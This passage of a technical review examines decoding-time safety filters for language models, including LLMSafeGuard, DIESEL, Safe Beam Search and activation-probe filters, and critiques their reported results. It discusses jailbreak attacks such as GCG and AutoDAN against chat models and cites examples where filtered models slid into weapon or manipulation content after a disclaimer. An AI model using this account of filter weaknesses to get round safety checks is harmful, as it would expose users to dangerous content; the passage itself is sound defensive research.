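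The check measures what a partial text resembles now rather than how it will end, so the guarantees for exact values don't apply. The evidence for the method therefore comes from experiments.

### How LLMSafeGuard checks candidates

LLMSafeGuard uses Sentence-BERT, a small model that turns a piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions agree, with 1 for identical directions and values near 0 for unrelated texts. The validator compares each candidate with the forbidden examples and applies one rule:

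reject candidate c if cos(c, e) ≥ 0.3 for any forbidden example e

Under this rule, adding an example can only increase the number of rejections. This makes it easy to cover a new kind of harm, but 0.3 is a low threshold, and a large collection may contain an example similar enough to a harmless sentence about an arrest to get it rejected. The score also depends more on a text's subject than on its purpose, so the check may reject a news report about a threat and miss dangerous advice written in bland language.

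The number of comparisons grows with the number of candidates times the number of examples. To save time, developers can group similar examples and keep only a share of each group.

With a beam width of 20, LLMSafeGuard needs 40 valid candidates at each checked step. If the validator rejects 15 of the first 40, the decoder checks the next 15 most probable ones, and so on.

Dong and colleagues noticed that the validator rejected 42% of candidates at the first step of the toxicity test but only 5% after 25 steps. They therefore made the decoder check less often as the candidates move away from the forbidden examples:

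next check = current step + ⌈2^(λ × (0.3 − similarity))⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and λ, set to 200, controls how quickly the gaps between checks grow as similarity falls. At a similarity of 0.30, the next check comes one step later. At 0.29 it comes after 4 steps, at 0.28 after 16, and at 0.27 after 64. Outputs in the toxicity test are only 50 tokens long, so a similarity of 0.27 means no further checks.

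The formula takes the minimum similarity between candidates and examples, but it is unclear what the minimum is taken over. It can't be all pairs, because some pair will almost always be unrelated and have a similarity near 0. A similarity of 0 would put the next check 2⁶⁰ steps away, yet the decoder checked 19.4 of the 50 steps on average. Perhaps Dong and colleagues find the closest example for each candidate and then take the lowest of those similarities. If so, one harmless candidate can postpone the checks on 39 doubtful ones. Taking the highest would be more cautious.

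The algorithm doesn't force a check on the last token either, so the decoder can return a text that the validator never checked in full. A final check would fix this with little extra computation.

The description of rollback also has gaps. Dong and colleagues write that the decoder rolls back when every candidate fails, but their printed algorithm requires the share of rejected candidates to exceed 1, which is impossible. The algorithm also clears its list of rejected candidates at every step, so it is unclear what keeps the search from repeating the same path.

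### Results on toxic language

The toxicity test used sentence openings that tend to lead to offensive continuations, such as a report of a man yelling "shut up you little". Dong and colleagues took prompts labelled "challenging" from a dataset, removed those that were already toxic, and kept 284. GPT-2 Medium generated 20 continuations of up to 50 tokens for each prompt, with a beam width of 20. The forbidden examples were toxic comments from the training split of the same dataset.

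Perspective, an automatic scoring service from Google, rated the results. A score of 0.9 means about nine in ten readers would find the text toxic.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, unfiltered | 0.788 | 5.60 | 0.120 |
| Same model, told to be non-toxic | 0.785 | 6.87 | 0.141 |
| ContrastivePrefix | 0.176 | 100.18 | 0.144 |
| CriticControl | 0.428 | 69.30 | 0.918 |
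| GeDi | 0.393 | 28.96 | 0.982 |
| LLMSafeGuard | 0.124 | 7.85 | 0.510 |

LLMSafeGuard had the lowest toxicity and, among the methods that steer or filter the model, the lowest perplexity. It took about four times as long as the unfiltered model and about half as long as GeDi or CriticControl. In one example, the prompt ends with a man shouting an obscenity. The unfiltered model repeats the obscenity several times (toxicity 0.71), while LLMSafeGuard continues with court documents and an arrest (toxicity 0.08).

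The three competing methods mainly steer the model rather than reject candidates. ContrastivePrefix trains small sets of numbers, called prefixes, that steer the model towards a kind of text. GeDi compares how well each possible next token fits the wanted and unwanted kinds of text, then reweights the tokens to favor the wanted kind. It can also remove tokens unlikely to belong to the wanted kind. In a sample from *GeDi* (2020), the paper that introduced the method, GPT-2 completes "Do I look like I give a" with a curse word, and GeDi steers it to "good impression?"

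CriticControl is closer to the theory in the previous section. Its critic, a small network trained by reinforcement learning, predicts from a partial text how well the finished text will score. The decoder uses this estimate in place of the true value function in the formula for exact conditioning.

Dong and colleagues report that LLMSafeGuard reduced toxicity by 29.7% compared with the best baseline, ContrastivePrefix. The table gives 29.5%, a difference that rounding could explain. They found no code for ContrastivePrefix, so they did not run it themselves and copied its results from *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes* by Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022). The reduction is 68% compared with GeDi, the safest competing method they ran.

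The results for the other two methods also depend heavily on the test. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022) introduced CriticControl in *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation* and reported a toxicity of 0.081 and a perplexity of 17.02 for it, compared with 0.217 and 60.03 for GeDi. In the table above, GeDi does better than CriticControl on both measures. Kim and colleagues used a larger GPT-2 model and 10,000 non-toxic prompts, and they too copied GeDi's results from earlier work. Neither comparison establishes which method is better, and the reversal is a reason not to give much weight to the exact size of LLMSafeGuard's lead.

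Human judgements might have helped, but Dong and colleagues collected none. Kim and colleagues collected some in a test where the model had to write positive film reviews. Judges found CriticControl more fluent than GeDi in 42% of comparisons and less fluent in 32%, which matches the ranking by perplexity. The judges were evenly split on positivity, although an automatic classifier had rated CriticControl higher. Readers may therefore notice no difference between texts that automatic measures score differently.

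A more basic problem with the perplexity comparison is that beam search gives low perplexity even without a filter, partly through repetition. Kim and colleagues ran CriticControl with top-10 sampling in their own detoxification test. If Dong and colleagues kept that setting, some of the gap between 69.30 and 7.85 reflects the difference between sampling and beam search rather than the safety method. A fairer test would run all the methods with the same decoding algorithm.

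The results are also uncertain because they rely on a single toxicity scorer, Perspective. The forbidden examples come from a dataset published by Jigsaw, the Google unit that developed Perspective. The validator may therefore have learned to avoid the kind of text that Perspective rates as toxic, and a different scorer could flag more violations.

The average also doesn't show how bad the worst outputs are. A mean toxicity of 0.124 could mean that every text is nearly harmless, or that one in ten scores 0.88 and the rest score 0.04. The second case would be much worse for a safety filter. Dong and colleagues ran each experiment five times, but this does little to reduce uncertainty about the filter, because beam search returns the same texts every time. A broader set of prompts would have been more useful.

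Finally, the experiment lacks a simple control that applies the same similarity check only to finished texts. The results therefore show that the whole system reduces toxicity, but not how much of the reduction comes from checking during the search. Scholak and colleagues made this comparison in the SQL experiments described earlier and found a large benefit from early checks.

### Results on copied passages

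For the second test, Dong and colleagues sampled 100 paragraphs from popular books, including *Harry Potter* and *Lolita*. They gave Meta's LLaMA-13b the book's title and the first 50 tokens of each paragraph and asked it to continue. The beam width was 2, the output limit was 200 tokens, and the forbidden examples were paragraphs from all the books in the collection.

They measured copying by the longest common subsequence, the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts. The definition allows gaps between the tokens, but the count in the printed example appears to cover an unbroken passage.

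| Method | Longest common subsequence (tokens) | Perplexity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13b, unfiltered | 11.09 | 2.31 | 17.6 |
| Same model, told not to plagiarise | 10.08 | 2.67 | 17.9 |
| LLMSafeGuard | 4.03 | 3.95 | 26.3 |

Dong and colleagues describe this as a 56.2% reduction, but their results show a larger one. The fall from 11.09 to 4.03 is 64%, and the fall to 4.03 from the 10.08 measured for the model told not to plagiarise is 60%. The filter increased the running time by about half.

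Language models assign high probability to passages they have memorised, so perplexity should rise when a model stops reciting one. The rise here is therefore not a sign of worse writing. In the printed example, the unfiltered model reproduces 48 tokens of a speech about the Sorting ceremony at Hogwarts. With the filter, it explains the ceremony in other words and shares only 6 consecutive tokens with the book.

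An average of 11 tokens is little copying, about half a sentence. The 48-token example suggests that the model copied long stretches of a few passages and almost nothing from most of the others. Dong and colleagues give no breakdown, so it is unclear whether the filter stopped the longest copies, which matter most for copyright.

Another of their experiments suggests that the filter blocks more than copied wording. When they cut the forbidden examples to a tenth of the collection, the average was 7.15, compared with 11.09 without the filter. If each example protected only its own paragraph, 90% of the test passages would have stayed at the unfiltered average, and the overall average would have been about 10.4. The filter probably has this wider effect because paragraphs from the same book resemble one another, so the validator pushes the text away from the book's characters and events in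 general. This reduces copying but can also reject an original sentence about Hogwarts. A filter for exact matches would avoid this problem but miss close paraphrases.

### What scheduled checking saves

Dong and colleagues compared their schedule with three simpler ones. Each validator call in the table is one round of checking, and a step can need several rounds because each rejected candidate must be replaced.

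| Schedule | Steps checked (toxicity test) | Validator calls (toxicity test) | Toxicity | Seconds (toxicity test) | Copied tokens (book test) | Seconds (book test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 50 | 187.0 | 0.106 | 0.722 | 3.54 | 34.5 |
| Every fifth step | 11.9 | 168.7 | 0.132 | 0.520 | 4.70 | 31.3 |
| Steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on | 8.5 | 159.4 | 0.163 | 0.505 | 5.51 | 27.6 |
| Set by similarity | 19.4 | 145.4 | 0.124 | 0.510 | 4.03 | 26.3 |

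Checking every step was the safest option in both tests. The similarity schedule took 29% less time in the toxicity test and 24% less in the book test, but toxicity rose by 17% and copying by 14%. It was safer than the other two schedules that skip steps, and about as fast or faster.

The doubling schedule checked about a sixth of the steps but needed only 15% fewer validator calls than checking every step. It needed about 19 calls per check, compared with about four when checking every token, because bad candidates had time to multiply between checks and the decoder had to search further for replacements.

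Judging by these counts, the decoder may go back over the skipped tokens after a rollback and check them one at a time. Checking every fifth step should take 10 checks for 50 tokens, but the average was 11.9, with 0.38 rollbacks per output, or about five extra checks per rollback. The same calculation for the book test gives about three, so the pattern is only suggestive. Checking more often on the second attempt would keep the search from repeating its earlier mistake.

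Longer gaps saved little more time. When Dong and colleagues raised λ from 200 to 500, the time stayed at about 0.51 seconds in the toxicity test and fell from 26.3 to 23.3 seconds in the book test. Toxicity rose from 0.124 to 0.169, and the copied sequence grew from 4.03 to 7.32 tokens.

The schedule also assumes that unsafe text appears early. This is reasonable when the prompt invites an insult, since a continuation that has moved on to court documents is unlikely to become insulting later. The assumption is riskier for long answers that start with harmless background and become unsafe later, because low similarity at the start could switch the checks off before they are needed. Neither test included such a case.

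All of these results come from the paper's first version, from 2024. Dong and colleagues revised it in May 2025, and they claim in the new abstract at least 38.6% less toxic output and 24.2% less time. The time figure is close to the 24% saving in the original book test. The toxicity figure matches no comparison in the first version's results, so it should not be combined with the numbers above.

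### The narrow range of workable thresholds

The threshold has a much larger effect than λ.

| Threshold | Toxicity | Perplexity (toxicity test) | Copied tokens (book test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.2 | no output | no output | no output |
| 0.3 | 0.124 | 7.85 | 4.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.282 | 6.56 | 4.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.526 | 5.75 | 5.98 |
| 0.6 | 0.512 | 5.67 | 6.88 |

With a similarity threshold of 0.1 or 0.2, the validator rejected nearly every candidate, and the decoder kept searching without end because LLMSafeGuard has no limit on tries and no fallback. At 0.4, toxicity was more than twice as high as at 0.3, the chosen setting.

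The threshold also appears in the scheduling formula, so raising it both loosens the rejection rule and can delay the next check. For example, the validator rejects a candidate with a similarity of 0.35 at a threshold of 0.3 but accepts it at 0.4. If that candidate's similarity sets the schedule, the next check then comes 1,024 steps later. Some of the extra toxicity at 0.4 may come from these missing checks rather than the looser rule. Repeating the study with a check at every step would separate the two effects.

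Dong and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.3 after comparing results in the same experimental setting as the main tests. Tuning a threshold on test data tends to overstate how well a method would work on new prompts, especially when small changes to the threshold matter so much. A different embedding model would also need a new threshold, because similarity scores for loosely related texts vary between models.

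The number of forbidden examples mattered less for toxicity than for copying. With half the examples, toxicity rose only from 0.124 to 0.149, but the copied sequence grew from 4.03 to 6.67 tokens. Dong and colleagues suggest that many toxic comments resemble each other, so removing some makes little difference, while book paragraphs overlap less.

The experiments used only prompts chosen to provoke a violation and did not measure false rejections, so they don't show how often the filter would spoil an ordinary answer. The failures at the 0.2 threshold are a warning sign, since they mean almost every continuation the model proposed had a similarity of at least 0.2 to some forbidden example. GPT-2 Medium is also an old, small model without safety training. A modern chat model would produce far fewer insults in response to these prompts, which leaves less for a filter to remove. The harder problem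 is a user who deliberately tries to get past the model's training.

### DIESEL and chat models

*DIESEL* (Ganon, Zolfi and colleagues, 2024; published at a conference in 2025) applies a similarity check to that problem. The method keeps a single text instead of a beam. At each step it adds each of the five most probable next tokens to the answer so far and compares each result with a list of forbidden concepts, which range from single words such as "Bomb" to full descriptions of a type of crime.

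A candidate's safety is 1 minus its highest similarity to any concept. DIESEL then picks the token with the highest combined score:

score = P(token) + 15 × range × safety

Here, range is the difference between the highest and lowest safety among the five tokens. Suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.90 and the lowest safety, 0.60, while another token has a probability of 0.05 and the highest safety, 0.90. The range is then 0.30. The first token scores 3.60 and the second scores 4.10, so DIESEL chooses the second. If the first token's safety were 0.80 and still the lowest, the range would be 0.10. The first token would then score 2.10 and the second 1.40, so DIESEL would choose the first.

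The safest token gains 15 × range² over the least safe one. Once the range exceeds about 0.26, this gain is more than 1, so no difference in probability can outweigh it. When the range is small, the model's probabilities usually determine the ranking. One more token changes the meaning of a long answer less than that of a short one, so the reranking probably has less effect as the answer grows.

DIESEL also stops and returns a fixed refusal if even the safest of the five tokens has a safety below 0.6, meaning that each of the five has a similarity above 0.4 to some forbidden concept. It never goes back to an earlier token.

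Ganon and colleagues tested DIESEL against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They tested three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, using harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, classified the answers as safe or unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe answers without and with DIESEL.

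| Attack | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 93% → 22% | 88% → 24% | 91% → 35% |
| AutoDAN | 61% → 19% | 93% → 15% | 69% → 19% |
| DeepInception | 5% → 2% | 44% → 12% | 54% → 19% |
| GCG | 7% → 5% | 65% → 20% | 90% → 40% |

The gains against the Adaptive attack are the most impressive, because none of the four other defences got below 78% on any model. DIESEL came third against DeepInception and fourth against GCG on Llama 3, although Ganon and colleagues write that it ranked first or second in every case. A filter that rejects prompts with unusually high perplexity stopped GCG completely on all three models, because that attack adds incoherent text to the prompt.

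DIESEL was less effective on versions of the models whose safety training had been undone. Across the five most common types of harm, Llama 3 still gave unsafe answers to an average of 41% of harmful requests, and Mistral to 32%. Adding one example of a refusal to the prompt brought Mistral's figure down to 19%, but that method was nearly useless against the Adaptive attack, with 92% of Mistral's answers still unsafe.

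As in the toxicity test, the filter and the judge overlap, because DIESEL's forbidden concepts include descriptions from the standard list of hazards that Llama Guard 3 uses to classify harm. The choice of concepts also had a large effect. In a separate test on Mistral, a list of 42 short terms reduced AutoDAN's success rate from 80% to 20%, while a list based on OpenAI's moderation categories reduced it only to 66%. All the lists combined reduced it to 8%. With the combined lists, GCG's success rate was 2.2% in this test but 20% in the main results, and Ganon and colleagues don't explain the difference.

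It is not clear whether DIESEL works mainly by finding a safer continuation or by refusing. Ganon and colleagues varied the number of tokens considered from 1 to 20 and found little change in safety. With only one token there is nothing to rerank, so this suggests that most of the safety gain comes from refusing. But safety improved when they gave the similarity score more weight, and that weight should matter only if reranking helps. They did not report how often DIESEL refused, which would have answered the question.

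The sample answers vary in quality. When asked for a website promoting racism, the filtered model described one about unity and respect. When asked for bomb-making instructions, it gave instructions for a time machine. Another answer ended partway through the word "hate", and another contained a leftover placeholder in place of the dangerous item. All four may count as safe, but only the first resembles a useful answer.

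DIESEL changed accuracy on ordinary questions by at most two percentage points, or one question, in samples of 50 each from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and SQuAD, a reading test. But few such questions come close to the forbidden concepts. Those concepts include "Virus", "Drugs" and "Weapons", so questions about medicine or military history would have been a harder test of false rejections. Ganon and colleagues report that raising the refusal threshold above 0.6 significantly reduced accuracy in their parameter study, but elsewhere they describe a threshold of 0.8 as preserving it.

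DIESEL took 1.27 times as long as ordinary decoding on Llama 3 and about twice as long on the other two models. It limits the added time partly by considering only five candidate tokens at each step and never revising a choice. Ganon and colleagues call the inability to revise a limitation, since a token can look harmless when chosen and later become part of an unsafe sentence. They suggest beam search as a possible remedy but expect it to add significant computation. LLMSafeGuard already uses beam search, but Dong and colleagues didn't test it on chat models or against jailbreaks, so the two sets of experiments don't show whether keeping several candidate sequences would make a similarity check harder to get around.

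## Experiments with safety signals read from the model itself

A similarity check uses only a candidate's words, but the model's internal activations may contain more information, including signs of where the text is heading. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues trained a model to predict a special token that marks unsafe text, and their decoder avoids candidates likely to lead to that token. Einbinder and colleagues left existing chat models unchanged and trained a small network to estimate the value function from their activations. Neither method runs a second language model during decoding.

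### Safe Beam Search

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored their web text for safety and inserted the special token, called a harmfulness tag, at random positions in every passage that scored as unsafe. The number of tags was 5% of the passage's length.

Because the positions are random, tags appear both before and after the harmful sentences. To predict a tag, the model must estimate from the text so far whether the whole passage is unsafe. This estimate resembles the value function, except that the model learns it from web pages rather than from its own continuations. Even if the text were certainly unsafe, a well-trained model would give the tag a probability of only about 5%, because the tag positions are unpredictable.

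The labels used to place the tags are imprecise. Each passage received the higher of two classifiers' scores. This rule caught 95% of the unsafe passages in a test set but also flagged many harmless ones. Some tags will therefore have ended up in harmless text, although Maini and colleagues write that this never happens.

Their decoder, Safe Beam Search or SafeBeam, repeats four steps:

1. Extend each of the K partial texts by its N most probable tokens.
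2. Run the model on every candidate and record the probability that the tag comes next.
3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. Keep the K most probable of the rest.

The second step accounts for most of the added computation, because the model must run on K × N candidates at each decoding step instead of K.

### What the 50% cut does

The following invented example has a beam width of 2 and three extensions per partial text, which gives six candidates. The tag probabilities differ greatly between the two prompts, but the order of the candidates is the same.

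| Candidate | Probability | Tag probability, harmless prompt | Tag probability, dangerous prompt | Result for both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.30 | 0.04% | 4.8% | discarded |
| b | 0.20 | 0.01% | 4.1% | kept |
| c | 0.15 | 0.03% | 4.6% | discarded |
| d | 0.10 | 0.02% | 4.4% | kept |
| e | 0.06 | 0.05% | 4.9% | discarded |
| f | 0.04 | 0.005% | 3.9% | pruned as improbable |

Like any rule that rejects a fixed share of candidates, SafeBeam uses only their order, so it makes the same choice for both prompts. It discards the most probable harmless candidate. For the dangerous prompt, it keeps b and d, even though both have tag probabilities above 4%, which means the model treats them as very likely unsafe.

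If the order of the tag probabilities is essentially random on harmless text, the most probable candidate has a 50% chance of surviving each step and about a one in a thousand chance of surviving ten steps in a row. SafeBeam will therefore probably make unnecessary changes to almost every answer of ordinary length.

When N, the number of extensions per partial text, is two, the cut leaves exactly K candidates, so the ranking by likelihood has no effect. A larger N gives likelihood more influence.

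One advantage of the cut for dangerous prompts is that it applies at every step. Even if all the candidates in the beam are unsafe, repeatedly removing the worse half can move the beam towards safer text, provided the model gives some safer continuations enough probability to be proposed. But the beam is not guaranteed to reach safe text before the answer has done harm.

The ablations by Maini and colleagues vary the training data and the tag but not the size or type of cut, so they don't show whether an absolute limit on the tag probability would work better.

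### Results before and after harmless fine-tuning

Maini and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts for which a classifier judged that the model had produced the harmful content. They tested the models after pretraining, after tuning them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and after fine-tuning them on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
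|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction and safety tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The first row uses unfinished harmful texts for the model to complete, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two, which use requests.

Safety tuning made all three systems look almost equally safe, but fine-tuning on harmless data then undid most of this for the standard model. Its rate rose from 1.6% to 38.8%, which is about 24-fold, although Maini and colleagues describe it as a near quadrupling. The rate for the safety-pretrained model rose by 22 percentage points, although they call this increase marginal. SafeBeam had a much smaller rise of 8.3 points.

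The paper's main result, a fall from 38.8% to about 8%, therefore comes from both training and decoding. Safety pretraining accounts for 15.8 points of the fall, and switching to SafeBeam accounts for another 14.7. After pretraining alone, the corresponding reductions are 15.3 and 17.2 points.

Even this split probably overstates the effect of the search. The 23.0% for safety pretraining matches an ablation result for a model trained on rewritten harmful text, refusal examples and moral lessons, apparently without the tag. If the two models are the same, the last column of the table adds both tag training and SafeBeam. A fair test would compare ordinary sampling, plain beam search and SafeBeam on the tagged model.

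Plain beam search is an important control because it often produces repetitive text. The classifier is instructed not to count vague or very short examples of harmful behaviour, so a degenerate answer can pass as safe. Maini and colleagues don't report perplexity or any other measure of quality for SafeBeam's outputs. They found that safety pretraining didn't increase unnecessary refusals on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics, but they compared only the two pretraining methods. They didn't run this test on SafeBeam, whose fixed cut is more likely to cause false rejections.

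Another ablation suggests that the tag works best when it is introduced early in training. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the attack success rate was about 8% for the model pretrained with the tag, compared with about 30% for one given the tag only during instruction tuning. The second model had standard pretraining, so it probably also lacked the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. Those three alone had lowered the rate from 38.8% to 23.0%, so the timing of the tag may explain only part of the difference.

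Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested timing more directly. They kept the data sources fixed and introduced the safety measures at the start of pretraining, after 20% or after 60%. SafeBeam gave the safest results when the measures began at the start, but top-k sampling usually did better when they began after 20% or 60%.

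This is some evidence that SafeBeam relies on what the model has learned about the tag. If SafeBeam helped only by replacing sampling with beam search, there would be no obvious reason for it to work better with an early start. But Sam and colleagues moved all the safety measures together, so other changes in the model could also explain the pattern.

They also describe a "short circuit", in which the model writes the tag itself and generation stops. The software running the model can then show a standard refusal. Some of SafeBeam's safety may therefore come from ending answers rather than steering them, so a test of its usefulness would need to count ended and steered answers separately.

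### Reading safety from an existing model

Sam and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' final-layer activations and found that an earlier start made safe and harmful text easier to separate. Einbinder and colleagues used a similar classifier, or probe, to filter the output of models without special pretraining.

The probe is a three-layer network trained on 16 or 24 sampled answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, labeled each answer as safe or unsafe. The probe learned to predict the whole answer's label at every token, including the first few.

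In these experiments, the decoder samples one token and draws another 39 only if the first falls below the threshold. If all 40 are below it, the decoder falls back to the token with the highest estimated value.

On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations released by Anthropic, the probe predicted the label almost as well from the first quarter of an answer as from the last. Its ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a random safe answer above a random unsafe one, was 0.95 in the first quarter and 0.96 in the last. This is probably because the prompt and the first words often show whether the model will comply.

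The estimates were less reliable as probabilities. Across three datasets, the average gap between predicted and actual safety was between 13 and 20 percentage points.

The experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4B. Einbinder and colleagues report the main figures by dataset without separating the models. Harmlessness is the share of answers that the judge labelled safe. The last column gives the share of safe answers that the threshold allows the filter to interrupt.

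| Dataset | Unfiltered | Value filter | Controlled decoding | Target false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.84 | 0.935 | 0.905 | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.76 | 0.935 | 0.795 | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 0.86 | 0.925 | 0.885 | 65% |

The filter cut the share of unsafe answers by 59% on HH-RLHF, 73% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 46% on BeaverTails, but it also wrongly rejected many candidates. The largest reduction came with a target of 85%, which Einbinder and colleagues advise against because it preserves little of the model's behaviour.

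Their appendix shows how the results change with the target. These figures are for HH-RLHF, with up to 40 sampled tokens per step.

| Target false rejection rate | Harmlessness | Answers left unchanged | Helpfulness | Fallback rate | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.830 | 83% | 0.500 | 0.5% | 68.9 |
| 25% | 0.895 | 64% | 0.475 | 1.5% | 65.4 |
| 45% | 0.935 | 44% | 0.450 | 4.5% | 61.7 |
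| 65% | 0.960 | 31% | 0.430 | 9.5% | 57.4 |
| 85% | 0.960 | 13% | 0.420 | 68.0% | 44.7 |

At a target of 5%, the filter had no measurable effect on safety. Harmlessness on BeaverTails was 0.865, compared with 0.86 without the filter, and even at a target of 25% it was only 0.855.

Missed violations don't seem to explain this. At the 5% target, the filter changed about 17 of every 100 answers on HH-RLHF. Without the filter, 84 of the 100 would have been safe and 16 unsafe, so false rejections account for only about four of the changes. The other 13 changes interrupted most of the unsafe answers, but the share of safe answers didn't rise. The calculation is rough because the figures come from samples of different sizes, but on BeaverTails it similarly gives about 10 of 14 unsafe answers interrupted.

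Finding a safe continuation was apparently harder. After a rejection, a low threshold lets the decoder stay close to its previous continuation, which can still lead to an unsafe answer if the safety estimates are inaccurate. A higher threshold forces a larger change but also interrupts more safe answers.

### Comparison with ARGS, CARDS and controlled decoding

Einbinder and colleagues compared their filter with three other decoders and gave all four the same probe. The comparison therefore mainly tests how each decoder uses the estimated values, not how accurate those values are.

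ARGS takes the 40 most probable tokens and chooses the one with the highest sum of probability and weighted value:

score = P(token) + w × V

Like DIESEL, it picks the best-scoring token instead of sampling. Controlled decoding samples 40 tokens, weights them by exp(λV) and draws one of them.

CARDS also rejects tokens, but its limit is soft. It always accepts a token whose value reaches its threshold, and otherwise accepts it with probability

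exp((V − threshold) / 0.1)

A token 0.1 below the threshold has a 37% chance of acceptance, and one 0.3 below has a 5% chance. The threshold rises steadily during the answer, so the decoder becomes stricter.

On HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, the value filter combined safety with helpfulness as well as the other methods did, and sometimes better. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it had no advantage in helpfulness. Its clearest advantage was in similarity to the unfiltered answers, which Einbinder and colleagues measured by comparing embeddings. This advantage was greatest for answers that were already safe, because the filter left many of them unchanged.

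The other methods changed every answer, but some of those changes may be unrelated to safety. Controlled decoding makes an extra random draw among its 40 tokens, so its text would usually differ from the original even if all the estimated values were equal. ARGS doesn't sample, so its text would differ too. Running each method without its safety score would show how much of the lost similarity comes from the score.

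### Adding noise to the estimates

Einbinder and colleagues next added random errors to the estimates, up to twice as large as the estimates' typical variation within an answer. With the largest errors, harmlessness went from 0.935 to 0.945 on HH-RLHF, which is within the margin of error. It fell to 0.875 on PKU-SafeRLHF and to 0.895 on BeaverTails. These figures were still better than those of the unfiltered models.

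The filter beat controlled decoding in 14 of the 15 comparisons, including the three without noise. However, controlled decoding ran at λ = 0.2, the weakest setting in the study. Einbinder and colleagues chose it to match the assumptions of their theorem, but at this strength a certainly safe token gets only 1.22 times the weight of a certainly unsafe one, so the quality of the safety estimates can have little effect on the results. The test therefore shows that the filter tolerates noise, but gives little evidence on whether it does so better than strong reweighting.

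The added errors may also have been small in absolute terms, because the probe's training penalises large changes between neighbouring tokens, which tends to keep variation within an answer low. Random errors are easier to handle than systematic ones, such as consistently overrating answers that include a disclaimer.

### How often the filter needs its fallback

The fallback rates appear to count answers that used the fallback at least once, not individual tokens. The rates were low except at the 85% target on HH-RLHF, where about two-thirds of answers used the fallback. On BeaverTails, the rate at that target was 7.5%.

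Sampling more tokens per step didn't reduce the fallback rate, which was 70% with ten samples and 71.5% with 80 at the 85% target on HH-RLHF. If bad luck in the sampling were the main cause of fallbacks, the rate should have fallen sharply. More likely, the tokens with reasonable probability under the model all had estimated values below the threshold.

Harmlessness was still 0.96 at this setting. The fallback picks the best of 40 tokens, which also pushes the answer towards safety, so the method did more than filter in most of these answers.

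The filter is fast when the first token passes, because the decoder then needs no further samples. Between the lowest and highest targets, speed fell by 35% on HH-RLHF and 23% on BeaverTails. Einbinder and colleagues found the speeds of all four methods broadly similar.

### The judge and the unsafe rewrites

The same Llama model labelled the probe's training data and judged the final results. The probe may therefore have learned the judge's mistakes, and a filter that repeats those mistakes will still score well with the same judge. A different judge, or human ratings of the filtered answers, would have tested this.

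Einbinder and colleagues labeled 280 answers themselves and agreed with the judge on 256, or 91.4%. They had revised the judge's instructions by hand to improve its agreement with people, so the figure may be too high if they used some of the same answers to make those revisions.

The remaining disagreement is large compared with the differences in the results. If the judge wrongly flagged 8.6% of safe answers, it would flag a larger share of a perfectly safe collection than the 6.5% it flagged on HH-RLHF after filtering. Its errors may instead be concentrated among unsafe answers, but Einbinder and colleagues give no breakdown.

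Some of its rules also differ from what most people would call safety. An answer that contains a slur counts as unsafe even if it quotes the word to condemn it, so a filter can raise its safety score by avoiding certain words. The helpfulness rules count obeying a harmful request as helpful and refusing it as unhelpful, so the fall in helpfulness from 0.50 to 0.42 on HH-RLHF is partly a result of better safety rather than a loss of useful answers.

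Einbinder and colleagues also print six pairs of answers from Mistral, and in three of them the filter turned a safe answer into an unsafe one. When asked about Molotov cocktails, the unfiltered model declined and suggested learning about their history. The filtered model said its information was for educational purposes only, then began to describe how to make the weapon. A question about making a crack pipe had a similar result at the 5% target. The third filtered answer began with an offer to explain how to prevent emotional manipulation, then listed tactics for manipulating people.

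The six pairs are illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens. But in all three failures, the filtered text added a disclaimer or a statement of good intentions before the harmful part, possibly because such phrases raise the estimated value. The filter would then select them even though they can also lead into the content it should prevent.

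## Experiments with a separate safety model guiding the search

A probe takes little compute because it reuses activations the model has already computed, but it can only be as good as the information in them. A decoder can instead send its candidates to a second model trained to judge text. This may be a cost model, which scores harmful text high, or a reward model, which scores good text high. It may also be a judge, which is a chat model with written instructions for rating answers.

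Running a separate safety model takes far more computation than a probe or a similarity check, and many of these models were trained on complete answers, so developers often score blocks of text instead of single tokens. With blocks of 32 tokens, a 128-token answer needs four rounds of scoring instead of 128.

A decoder can use the scores to reject candidates, rank them, or both. In this invented example, bold type marks the candidate each rule selects.

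| Candidate | Helpfulness | Harm | Reject if harm exceeds 10, then rank by helpfulness | Helpfulness − 0.2 × harm | Helpfulness − harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 12 | rejected | **6.6** | −3 |
| B | 6 | 8 | **6** | 4.4 | −2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | **1** |

A fixed limit selects B, the most helpful candidate within the limit. A weighted sum selects A if harm has a small weight and C if it has a large one. No weight selects B, because B scores higher than A only at weights above 0.75 and higher than C only at weights below 0.57. A weighted sum can therefore select a harmful answer because it is very helpful, or a nearly useless answer because it is slightly safer than an acceptable one.

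### InferenceGuard

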